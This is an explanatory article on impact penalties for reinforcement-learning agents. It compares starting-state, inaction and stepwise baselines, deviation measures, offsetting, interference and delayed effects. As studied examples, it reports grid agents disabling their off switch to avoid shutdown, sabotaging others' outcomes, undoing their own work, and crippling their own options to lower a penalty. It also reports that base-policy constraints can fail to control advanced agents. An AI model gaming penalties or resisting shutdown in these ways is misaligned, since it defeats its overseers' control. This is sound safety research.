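# Impact penalties for AI agents: choosing a baseline, weighing unforeseen consequences, and dividing up outcomes

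## What an impact penalty is and what its designer must decide

An impact penalty is a number that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward, and it grows the more the agent changes the world. The designer still rewards the agent for finishing its task, but the penalty makes the agent prefer ways of finishing that leave everything else mostly unchanged. This way, the designer doesn't have to list in advance everything the agent shouldn't break. Most work on impact penalties concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

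*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two household examples. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A cook has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Without a penalty, both agents do something they can't undo. But the robot could walk round the vase and lose only a little time, so a good penalty should stop the robot from breaking the vase and let the cook break the eggs. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a *side effect* on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent doesn't need in order to achieve its objective. By this definition, the broken vase is a side effect and the broken eggs are not.

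### Why a list fails, and why a freeze fails too

The designer could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but the robot could also do many other kinds of damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that it might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that no designer will think of every such thing. The agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out, so it will wreck those things for even a tiny gain on the task.

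Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into two parts and argue that the difficulty lies in the second. The first part concerns the task, which designers anticipate fairly well because it is their reason for building the agent. The second concerns how to behave in the world generally, and it would have to cover everything that can happen. In practice, designers write a reward, watch the agent, patch the reward and repeat, with no guarantee that the agent will behave well in the next new situation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, calls explicit lists of what the agent must avoid "labor-intensive and brittle". Such a list also has to grow with the agent's power. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a designer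 who starts with "don't kill anyone" and soon has to add imprisonment, then lost happiness, then lost liberty.

A general penalty for changing things removes the need to list every harmful change, but it assumes that unplanned changes are mostly bad. Amodei and colleagues argue that the present arrangement of the world may already reflect what people want, so disturbing it tends to make it worse. A vase, for example, is where it is because somebody put it there. This is a claim about averages, and it is weaker where the present arrangement is bad.

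The opposite extreme is to tell the agent to change nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strict ban on making the starting state unreachable would forbid cracking an egg to make an omelette, however large the reward. If the designer instead penalizes distance from the starting state, the agent resists changes from any source, including other people. The instruction to change nothing is also impossible to follow literally, because everything an agent does or doesn't do moves particles, and the differences compound over time. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge. The designer wants the agent to change little that matters, and so must define both "little" and "matters" numerically.

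### The penalised reward

A *state* is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as a step to the left. It takes the world from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. After each step the agent receives a number called a *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward. That total usually involves *discounting*, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 that is ten steps away adds about 17 to the total. The *no-op* is the action that stands for doing nothing, as if the agent were switched off for that step.

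With an impact penalty, the agent's reward at step t becomes

rₜ − β · d(sₜ ; s′ₜ)

Here rₜ is the ordinary task reward and sₜ is the actual state. The *baseline* s′ₜ is the state the designer compares it with. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β, the *penalty strength*, sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of impact. The semicolon is a reminder that the order of the states can matter, since breaking a vase is much easier than restoring it. Lindner and colleagues write λ for the penalty strength, and Armstrong and Levinstein write μ, but the formula has the same form. The baseline serves only to measure change, not as a score for the agent to beat. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws this distinction between the literature on impact penalties and work that uses inaction as a standard of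 performance.

One of Krakovna and colleagues' test grids gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each move. Suppose the robot's straight path takes four moves and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six and leaves it intact. Without a penalty, the straight path scores 46 and the detour 44, so the robot breaks the vase. If a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation, penalised once at the end, the detour scores higher when β exceeds 2. Suppose also that the omelette is worth 50 points and needs two eggs, each counting as one unit. The cook still makes it as long as β is below 25. Any β between 2 and 25 therefore gives the behaviour people want from both agents.

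The formula does not test whether an effect was *necessary*, though. The penalty applies to the eggs as well as the vase, and the cook breaks the eggs anyway because the meal is worth more than the penalty. If the vase stands in a corridor where the detour takes thirty extra moves, then at β = 5 the robot goes straight through it, although it had another way round. How well the penalty separates side effects from other effects therefore depends on how well its size is set.

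### What goes into the deviation measure

So far d has been a number pulled out of the air. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers the best-known proposals:

d(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each x is a *source of value*, meaning something the agent might later have to achieve, such as reaching a particular state or scoring well under a particular goal. Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could do at x starting from state s. For each source, the formula subtracts what the agent could achieve now from what it could achieve at the baseline, applies a function f to the difference and multiplies the result by a weight wₓ. It then adds up the results for all the sources.

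Suppose a robot has only two sources of value, putting flowers in the vase and sweeping the far side of the room. At the baseline, with the robot still by the door, their values are 1 and 0.8. After the robot crosses the room and breaks the vase, the values are 0 and 0.9, because the flowers have become impossible and the sweeping slightly easier. Subtracting these from the baseline values gives differences of 1 and −0.1. The deviation for this outcome depends on the designer's choice of f and the weights. If f counts only losses, by replacing negative numbers with zero, and each source has a weight of one half, the deviation is 0.5. If f instead counts all changes, by taking absolute values, the deviation is 0.55. If f counts only losses but the weights are 0.9 for flowers and 0.1 for sweeping, the deviation is 0.9.

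One of the four things the designer must decide is the baseline, which may be the world as it was when the agent was deployed, as it would be if the agent had done nothing since then, or as it would be if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

The designer must also choose the sources of value and their weights. *Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, treats every possible state as a source. *Attainable utility* methods instead use a set of goals and measure how much reward the agent could still obtain under each. Both commonly weight their sources equally, but Krakovna said on AXRP that she doubted a useful measure could be neutral about values. She described an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special. The measure can't distinguish special water from ordinary water without some information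 about what people care about. She suggested that this information could enter through the weights or through the way the designer describes states. The description alone can affect whether something counts as changing. Amodei and colleagues give the case of a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of the room under one description and constantly changing under another.

The function f determines whether the agent is penalized for gains. If f counts only losses, the agent can acquire new abilities without penalty, whereas counting all changes penalizes those gains too. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists as a bonus of attainable utility that it gives the agent a reason not to amass power. However, counting all changes also penalizes changes that everybody would welcome.

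The designer's remaining decision is how strong to make the penalty. The vase and omelette example left a wide gap, between 2 and 25, in which to set the strength, but real tasks may leave less room. Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher whose posts started this line of work, judged in *Reduced impact AI* that most values are useless, because the agent either pursues its goal as if there were no penalty, when the value is too small, or becomes "a complicated way of doing nothing", when it is too large. *RLVP* (2026) reports an example of the second failure. In training runs that penalized the agent's conduct and gave no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero every time. That penalty was for breaking rules along the way rather than for changing the world, but the same reasoning applies, since an agent that is only penalized for mistakes does best by not trying.

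### Two senses of "unforeseen"

People often describe impact penalties as protection against unforeseen consequences, but "unforeseen" can mean two different things. First, a consequence can be *unlisted*, meaning that the designer never thought of it, though the agent may predict it. In the vase example, the robot's model of the room includes the vase and predicts the smash, but without a penalty the robot gives the smash no negative weight. Lindner and colleagues mean unlisted effects when they trace side effects to considerations that nobody anticipated.

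A consequence can also be *unpredictable*, meaning that the agent's own model can't forecast it when the agent acts. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter picks Alice over Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Although the effect is enormous, Armstrong and Levinstein think it shouldn't count as high impact, because any small thing could have swung an election that close.

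Whether a penalty ignores the breakfast depends on whether it forecasts each world before comparing them. Suppose the result is a fair coin toss after either breakfast. Alice's chance of winning is one half with apricots and one half with biscuits, so the difference between the two forecasts is zero. But if the penalty instead measures how often the two worlds have different winners, and the tosses are independent, the difference is large, because the winners differ half the time. Armstrong described this problem in 2012 with the example of a hurricane that the AI's existence would cause in some unpredictable place, and he wanted the penalty to forecast each world separately and then subtract. Naiff and Goel agree that only predictable impact should count.

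But which effects are predictable depends on the agent. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent with a powerful physics engine that can predict the consequences of its every action in a chaotic environment. The penalty then includes effects that a weaker agent would have ignored, and the stronger agent may hardly act at all. Conversely, a consequence that is both unlisted and unpredictable isn't penalized. If the designer doesn't know that a cleaning fluid is poisonous and the agent's model doesn't include that fact, no deviation measure of this kind will penalize the poisoning.

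It is tempting to fill such gaps with the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. A designer who doesn't know which of a hundred goals will matter gives each a weight of 1/100, and someone who can't tell whether apricots favour Alice or Bob treats the two as equally likely. (When Amodei and colleagues write that a reward function expresses "indifference" they mean only that it is silent about something, which is another matter.)

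Applying the principle requires a *partition*, a division of everything that might happen into separate outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein build theirs from a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same outcome when all the variables agree. The choice of partition can change the probabilities. In the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, for example, separate applications of the principle give red, black and blue a probability of one half each, which adds up to an impossible 3/2.

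### Where the idea came from

Armstrong posted the first version on the forum LessWrong in 2012, as *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. In his setup, a "master" AI's only action is to write the code for a second AI and send it down a wire. A random event occasionally erases the code on the way, and the world after an erasure serves as the baseline. The master's goal is to get paperclips, up to a limit of a thousand, and it is penalized for the difference between its forecasts of the world with and without the erasure. It compares the forecasts using a vast questionnaire, covering everything from the GDP of every country to the number of lolcats people view each minute. One commenter objected that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto its baseline path, so the penalty would give it a reason to seize more influence.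 The following year, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong tried to turn one of his proposals into a worked example, which he described as non-realistic.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the question to machine-learning researchers in 2016. Its example was an office cleaning robot rather than a superintelligence, and it proposed giving the agent either a preference for low impact or a limited "budget" of impact. Some early methods used the starting state as the baseline and measured how hard it would be to return there. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compared the world with one in which nobody had switched the agent on, and measured the distance between the two in their list of variables. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure independently, and argued that both approaches had combined them badly.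 Researchers still work on one or two parts of the penalty at a time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, builds on attainable utility but replaces its value estimates with arbitrary scoring functions and its fixed penalty strength with one that the system adjusts as it runs.

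## Choosing the baseline: the starting state, inaction, or one step of inaction

The baseline separates the agent's effects from everything else that happens. Suppose somebody switches on a robot at noon, and the designer wants to measure its impact at ten past twelve. The starting-state baseline is the room as it was at noon. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be at ten past twelve if the robot had stood idle since noon. The stepwise inaction baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had done everything it actually did until a moment ago, and then stood idle for its latest step. In symbols, the baseline s′ₜ is

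- s₀, for the starting state;
- the state that t no-ops in a row would produce from s₀, for inaction;
- the state that one no-op would produce from sₜ₋₁, for stepwise inaction.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced stepwise inaction in *Conservative Agency*. They read each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who chooses the starting state assumes that people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. One who chooses inaction assumes that the processes under way at that moment would go on arranging things well. One who chooses stepwise inaction assumes that those processes also respond to the agent, as when somebody sees that the robot has moved a chair and puts a lamp in the gap.

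Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state and inaction baselines in 2018 and added the stepwise baseline in a 2019 revision. These were early proof-of-concept experiments on very small grids. In the revision, the agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. The researchers combined each baseline with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and *unreachability*, which is how hard it is for the agent to get from the actual state to the baseline state. They ran versions that counted only losses and versions that counted all changes. For the two reachability measures, they also ran a "discounted" version, in which a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable, and an undiscounted version, in which it matters only whether the agent can eventually reach the state.

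For each combination they tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300, kept the one with the best score, and averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent did what the designers wanted, and 0 means it did the bad thing that the grid brings out. The agent never observed this score, and a perfect model supplied the outcome of every no-op. So the results show each penalty at its best, under conditions no real designer would have.

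### The starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, because the designer only needs a record of how things were and doesn't have to simulate what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. If the robot is the only thing in the room that moves, this record is also enough to measure its impact, since the robot must have caused any difference from it.

But other things usually do move. Turner and colleagues mention the hands of a clock, which drift away from the starting state whether or not a robot is present. The agent is penalized for that drift as if it had caused it, and it can reduce the penalty by stopping the clock. Stopping changes that the agent didn't cause in order to avoid a penalty is called *interference*.

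The Sushi grid shows interference in its simplest form. A conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it, and the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for a meal it had no part in. In Krakovna and colleagues' results, agents using this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it mostly had no reason to go near the sushi. The penalty therefore caused the interference, and it did so at all eight penalty strengths tested. With either inaction baseline, every penalty scored close to 1, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too.

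Unreachability also avoided interference under the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent's actions couldn't change the penalty. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on the DeepMind Safety Research blog, points out that the starting state in this grid can never be reached again. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and works like a fixed penalty for moving. This gives the agent no reason to take the sushi, but it also wouldn't discourage the agent from breaking things.

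The starting-state baseline did well on the vase problem below. In another grid, the agent could disable its off switch to keep the episode going until it reached its goal, but it left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline. Still, interference is a serious fault wherever people live and work, since most of what they do changes the starting state. Naiff and Goel drop the baseline from their review at this point because they don't think anybody wants that much stagnation.

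### Inaction since deployment

With the inaction baseline, the clock keeps time and the person eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts, so the agent incurs no penalty for either. The drawback is that someone must work out what would have happened without the agent's actions, which requires a way to simulate the environment. "Inaction" also needs a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with one in which nobody had switched the agent on, while later work mostly imagines an agent that is present but idle. These can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as Lindner and colleagues note; an idle robot can still block a doorway.

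This baseline creates a new problem whenever the agent's task is to change what would otherwise have happened. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase on a conveyor belt. If nobody acts, the vase falls off the end and breaks. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to stop there. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as impact. To avoid the penalty, the agent can collect the reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break. This is called *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline.

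Suppose the reward for saving the vase is 1, the penalty is 0.3 for every step on which the world differs from the baseline, and the discount is 0.9. A charge of 0.3 on every step from now on adds up to 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. The agent has three plans to choose from:

- Save the vase and stand still: 1 − 3 = −2.
- Do nothing: 0.
- Save the vase and put it back one step later: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, or a little less if the vase then reaches the end of the belt late.

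The agent chooses the third plan, and the vase breaks. Lowering the penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of c per step, saving the vase and standing still is worth 1 − 10c, while saving it and putting it back is worth 1 − c, which is higher for any c above zero. At c = 0.05, the agent prefers saving the vase and standing still (0.5) to doing nothing (0), but it still prefers putting the vase back (0.95). Above c = 1, it does nothing. The designer can't get the agent to save the vase and stand still by tuning the penalty strength, because the agent is penalized again on every step that the vase stays safe.

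Even with this baseline, the deviation measure can sometimes remove the incentive to put the vase back. Suppose the measure counts only states that the agent can no longer reach at all. An agent that has saved the vase can still reach the broken-vase state by putting the vase back and waiting, so the penalty is zero. Standing still and putting the vase back are then both worth 1, and even a tiny negative reward for moving makes the agent prefer to stand still.

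This works only if the measure ignores how long it takes to reach a state. If the broken-vase state is three steps away and each step multiplies its reachability by 0.99, then reachability falls from 1 to 0.97, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.03 per step for as long as the vase is safe. That is a tenth of the earlier penalty, but it still makes putting the vase back the better plan when moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

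Results on the Vase grid support this. The agent got 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and lost none for moving, and the episode lasted 20 steps. Without an impact penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, it scored 0 under the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability, because it took the vase off and put it back. It did the same under every version that counted all changes. Under the undiscounted versions that counted only losses, it left the vase where it was safe. The exception to this pattern was discounted attainable utility counting only losses, under which the agent avoided offsetting some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because the learning process had not converged.

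These results also qualify the paper's earlier claim, made in 2018, that relative reachability was the only penalty tested that behaved well on every grid. The main experiments behind that claim used the undiscounted version, which doesn't penalize changes that the agent can reverse. A designer who also wants to penalize reversible disruption, such as a robot leaving all the furniture in the garden, can't rely on that version and so needs a different baseline.

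Counting only losses has another drawback. With the inaction baseline, it could protect the vase but not the off switch. In the off-switch grid, agents with this baseline disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. An agent that avoids shutdown has gained abilities compared with a baseline in which it's off, and a penalty on losses doesn't count those gains.

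### One step of inaction

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise baseline to remove the repeated penalty. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from its current state. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off the belt, so the agent receives no further penalty for doing nothing.

With the same numbers as before, the agent receives a single penalty of 0.3 for taking the vase off, so saving it and then standing still is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Putting the vase back now counts as a new departure from doing nothing and adds another penalty of 0.3, or 0.27 after one step of discounting. That plan is worth only 0.43, so the agent saves the vase and doesn't put it back. The strength of the penalty again has its ordinary effect, and the agent saves the vase whenever the single penalty is below 1.

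In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well on the Sushi and Vase grids. Across those grids and the Box grid, which tests for irreversible damage, the best combinations were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline on the off-switch test, because the assumptions behind their calculation didn't hold there.

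Turner and colleagues built tests for both incentives into their own set of grids. In one, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent's route to its goal may block the pallet. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for rescuing a vase from a belt and can then put it back. Each side effect subtracts 2 points from a score the agent never sees, so an agent that finishes the task but causes the side effect scores −1, below an agent that does nothing. This scoring is sensible because a penalty that makes the agent idle would otherwise look perfectly safe.

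### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline starts from the agent's current state at each step, so it includes the effects of anything the agent has already set in motion. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. At the moment of release, the only difference from doing nothing is that the vase is in the air instead of in the agent's hand. When the vase hits the ground a few seconds later, doing nothing at that step would also have led to a broken vase, so a penalty that only compares the states one step later never counts the breakage itself.

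Turner and colleagues work out how large such an error can be. Suppose the penalty tracks a single goal, staying switched on, which earns 1 point per step. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, it can collect 1 / (1 − γ) points. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second and collect γ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, these come to 250 and 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being off would make it 250. Their version of attainable utility that used only this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test, and they gave this as the reason.

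The repair is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model to simulate two futures. In one it takes the action it is considering and then does nothing for a number of steps, and in the other it does nothing from the start. The penalty compares the states at the end of the two simulations:

d( state after aₜ and then τ − 1 no-ops ; state after τ no-ops )

where aₜ is the action and τ is the length of the simulation. For the dropped vase, the simulation that begins with letting go ends in broken china, and the other ends with the vase still in the agent's hand. The agent pays for the breakage when it lets go. In the off-switch case, the agent is still running at the end of one simulation and shut down at the end of the other, so the penalty is large.

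Rollouts need a model of the environment and must run long enough for delayed effects to appear. Turner and colleagues ran theirs to the ninth step in episodes of at most 20 steps, but a slow leak behind a wall might take months to show. Simulating inaction can also give a misleading forecast. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. In the rollout it takes off and then does nothing, so it never prepares to land and is penalized for a fall it had not planned. They suggest that the simulated agent follow its current policy after the action instead of doing nothing.

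### When the agent should undo its own work

With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for delayed harm when it sets the harm up, and preventing the harm later doesn't cancel the penalty. Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that this is a basic weakness of the stepwise baseline, and that it comes from the same feature that prevents offsetting.

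In one of her examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. The door being open is then the default, so the agent has no reason to close it behind itself. In a fuller version, which Lindner and colleagues take from a paper that Krakovna and others wrote the same year, wind blows in through the open door and knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout from that moment includes the breakage. If the agent then closes the door on its way out and the vase survives, it has still been penalized.

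In her other example, an agent must drive a car down a straight road from A to B, with a red light on the way where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, it keeps moving by default. Suppose reaching B is worth 30, the pedestrian's death counts as 10 units of impact, and the penalty strength is 1. When the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent receives a penalty of 10. At the light, doing nothing now leads to hitting the pedestrian, so driving on adds no further penalty. Braking saves the pedestrian, which is a large change from the default, so a measure that counts all changes adds another penalty of 10. Driving on is therefore worth 20 and braking is worth 10. A measure that counts only losses might not penalize braking, but braking still delays the reward, so the agent drives on.

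Under the inaction baseline, the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive. If the designer applies the penalty once, at the end, hitting the pedestrian leaves the agent with 20 and braking leaves it with 30 (ignoring the small delay and the impact of moving the car), so it brakes. Braking is offsetting, because the agent is undoing the result of its own acceleration. Offsetting is desirable here because it saves the pedestrian's life, unlike in the vase case, where it defeated the purpose of the task.

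Vika's trade-off is therefore between penalizing delayed effects properly and preventing the agent from undoing its work. Which matters more depends on whether the effect is part of the task's goal. The agent took the vase off the belt to save it, so it should leave the vase intact. The open front door is only a side effect of going to the shop, so the agent should close it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo effects in both cases, and the inaction baseline creates it in both, because neither baseline contains any information about the task's purpose.

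She proposed to put that information into the task reward. The designer rewards the agent on every step that the vase is off the belt, rather than once for taking it off. With a reward of 1 per step and the earlier penalty of 0.3 per step, saving the vase and then standing still is worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, while putting it back after one step is worth 0.7. The agent therefore leaves the vase off the belt, and the designer can keep the inaction baseline, which makes the agent close doors and stop at lights. The reward can't list everything the agent shouldn't do, but it is meant to specify what the agent should achieve.

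Lindner and colleagues don't accept this as a solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects that come with the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward throughout. And an agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to stay switched on. In the example, it would lose 6.3 of its 7 points if it were shut down after one step. This last objection seems the most serious to me, because the number of points at stake grows with the length of time the agent cares about.

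Where rewards are rare and mark real achievements, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. After the agent has saved the vase, the comparison world begins with the vase already safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as impact. On the trip to the shop, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the comparison world still has a closed front door when the agent leaves the house. Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent plans a block of steps at once and compares the result with inaction since the start of that block. The agent then has a reason to undo recent changes but not old ones. They think this is roughly what people want, because reversing an old change can do severe harm if others have since made decisions that rely on it.

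Lindner and colleagues prefer to use cause and effect to decide what the agent may undo. Given a causal graph of the environment, the designer could identify every effect of reaching the goal and forbid the agent to undo those effects, while leaving it free to undo anything else. This handles both the vase and the door, but someone has to supply the graph, and the method as stated covers only tasks with a definite goal state. In 2021 they still called offsetting an unsolved problem.

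The inaction baseline also has the practical drawback of lacking the *Markov property*, which standard reinforcement learning methods rely on. Here, the property means that the agent can compute the penalty without knowing the path that led to the current situation. The stepwise baseline has this property because it depends only on the previous state, whereas the inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Vika suggests either drawing one baseline state at random from a simulated future of inaction, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a simulation of the agent's whole policy with one of inaction. Simulating the policy requires a complete model of the environment, while simulating inaction requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

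### Dynamic inconsistency

In a reply to Vika's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the agent's current preferences conflict with its later ones. He argued that an agent with an attainable utility penalty would sometimes give up reward to remove one of its own future options. An ordinary reward-maximizer never would, because it can always leave the option unused.

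His argument uses a robot on a grid with two buttons. In a variant, the robot walks down a corridor to a goal. It starts seven steps from a red button, passes within one step of it, and finishes seven steps away on the other side. The penalty is based on how well the robot could do at pressing the red button, which is worth 1, with a discount of 0.9. From n steps away, that value is 0.9ⁿ. Every step of the walk raises or lowers this value, and each change adds to the penalty. The total penalty for the walk is about 0.50 after discounting.

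Now suppose the button lies to the south of the corridor, and the robot can begin by disabling its own ability to move south for 31 turns. The value of the red-button goal falls from 0.478 to 0.034, since the robot would have to wait 31 turns and then take a step. This incurs a one-time penalty of 0.444. Walking along the corridor then adds no penalty, because the robot would have to wait for the same moment wherever it stood. Disabling itself first therefore gives a lower total penalty than walking without doing so. The robot never intended to press the red button, so disabling itself doesn't prevent anything it would have done. The penalty still applies because it measures changes in what the robot could do.

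Armstrong first raised this argument against the stepwise baseline, then extended it to the starting-state and inaction baselines. Under either of those, the comparison world has a robot seven steps from the button, with a value of 0.478. A robot that has to pass closer would gain by making sure it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven turns. The inconsistency arises because the deviation measure depends on what the agent could achieve with its available actions, and the agent can change which actions are available. A penalty on the plain distance between two states doesn't have this problem. Armstrong added that whether the agent formally counts as inconsistent depends partly on how the designer records its limits. If "can't move south" is recorded as a fact about the state rather than as a missing action, the agent counts as consistent even though it still disables itself.

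## When doing nothing is harmful or undefined

So far the no-op has been harmless, because a household robot that stops acting just stands there. But suppose an agent takes over a car from its human driver on a highway, a few seconds before a bend. Here the no-op means letting go of the wheel, so the car runs straight into the barrier. Lindner and colleagues use a highway car to argue that a baseline built on inaction isn't always safe.

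Under the stepwise baseline, the crash happens in the comparison world. If the agent lets it happen, the actual world matches the baseline and the penalty is zero. If the agent steers round the bend, the absence of a crash counts as a change and the agent incurs a penalty. Suppose the road has five bends, arriving is worth 30, the penalty strength is 1, and a crash counts as 10 units under a measure that counts all changes. Steering through all five bends incurs a total penalty of 50, which is more than arriving is worth, so the agent does better by letting go at the first bend and scoring zero. The designer can get the agent to drive by lowering the penalty strength below 0.6, but this also weakens the protection for everything else along the road.

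A measure that counts only losses penalizes neither the steering nor the crash, and it hardly penalizes anything else. An agent in a wrecked car can reach very few states, so the baseline leaves the agent little to lose by, say, scraping another car. Inaction rollouts don't help. In one simulation the agent steers and then lets go, and in the other it lets go immediately, so the penalty compares two wrecks a short distance apart.

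The inaction baseline solved the earlier red-light case because the car would never have moved without the agent. Here the car was already moving when the agent took over, so it would still hit the barrier if the agent had done nothing since deployment.

"Doing nothing" can also be ambiguous. Switching off a car's driving agent for one step might leave the wheel slack, hold it at its last angle, or trigger a built-in system that stops the car. Inaction could also mean that nobody ever deployed the agent. That is a sensible baseline if a human would otherwise be driving, but if the car has no other driver, the baseline is a car that never left the garage. Applying this baseline to every car at once gives an empty highway, so ordinary traffic counts as impact because it slows everybody down.

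### Replacing the no-op with a better policy

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note that a designer can define inaction as following a baseline policy that doesn't always choose the no-op, such as one that experts know to be safe for the task. For the car, this policy might keep to the lane, hold a moderate speed and brake for obstacles. A crash then deviates from the baseline by 10 units, and following the bend doesn't deviate at all.

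To write this policy, the designer must know what safe behaviour looks like in every situation the task can bring. Lindner and colleagues say that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks. But the designer doesn't need to list everything people value. A lane-keeping policy never drives over a flower bed, so the penalty can protect flower beds that nobody thought to mention.

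In the discussion under Vika's post on baselines, Alex Turner, *Conservative Agency*'s lead author, suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour and using it for the stepwise comparison. The agent would improve on this policy but be penalised for large departures from it. The designer wouldn't have to write the policy by hand, but would need training data that shows what normal behaviour is.

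A learned baseline is also less trustworthy than the policy it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* studies agents that are penalized according to how improbable their behaviour is under a base policy, as language models are in some kinds of training. The paper proves that when the base policy is only a predictive model of a trusted policy, this constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. It also reports supporting evidence from training a language model, though it notes that the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure exactly.

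This kind of penalty equals ln(1/p) when the agent always chooses an action that has probability p under the base policy. If the base policy is a trusted driver who would never turn into oncoming traffic, p is zero for that turn and the penalty is infinite. But examples of the driver's behaviour can't prove that p is zero, so a model trained only on them might give the turn a probability of one in a thousand in an unfamiliar situation. The penalty would then be about 6.9, and a large enough reward would outweigh it.

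The designer could instead use a person as the baseline. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced delegative reinforcement learning, which Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed. The agent can occasionally delegate an action to an outside advisor, which helps it avoid traps, or mistakes it can't recover from. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes the baseline Kosoy proposed for this setting in 2021 as the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human.

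An agent can meet that standard trivially by never acting for itself. One way to do better is to sample from the best fraction φ of the things the human might do. If the human's own behaviour leads to disaster with probability ε, the agent's behaviour does so with probability at most ε/φ, because the disasters can fill at most ε/φ of the chosen fraction even if all of them fall inside it. For example, if a driver crashes on one trip in 10,000 and the agent samples from the best tenth of what the driver might do, the agent crashes on at most one trip in 1,000. However, this method limits the agent to things the human might have done.

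Delegation doesn't need a list of values either, because the person's values already shape what they do. But the designer must know that the person is competent in this particular arrangement. Somebody who drives well alone may drive badly when given the wheel for one second during the agent's manoeuvre. Delegation also provides no human behaviour to compare with for tasks that no person can do, such as making corrections every millisecond.

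Another possible baseline is what people expected the agent to do, which fits ordinary intuition. When another driver swerves into your lane, you compare the swerve with that driver staying in lane, not with the driver falling asleep at the wheel or never leaving home. This baseline was suggested as a way to describe what makes events feel impactful to people, though, and nobody has a clear way to implement it in code. The designer would need a model of people's expectations, which are subjective and hard to elicit, and one person may hold conflicting expectations about the same event.

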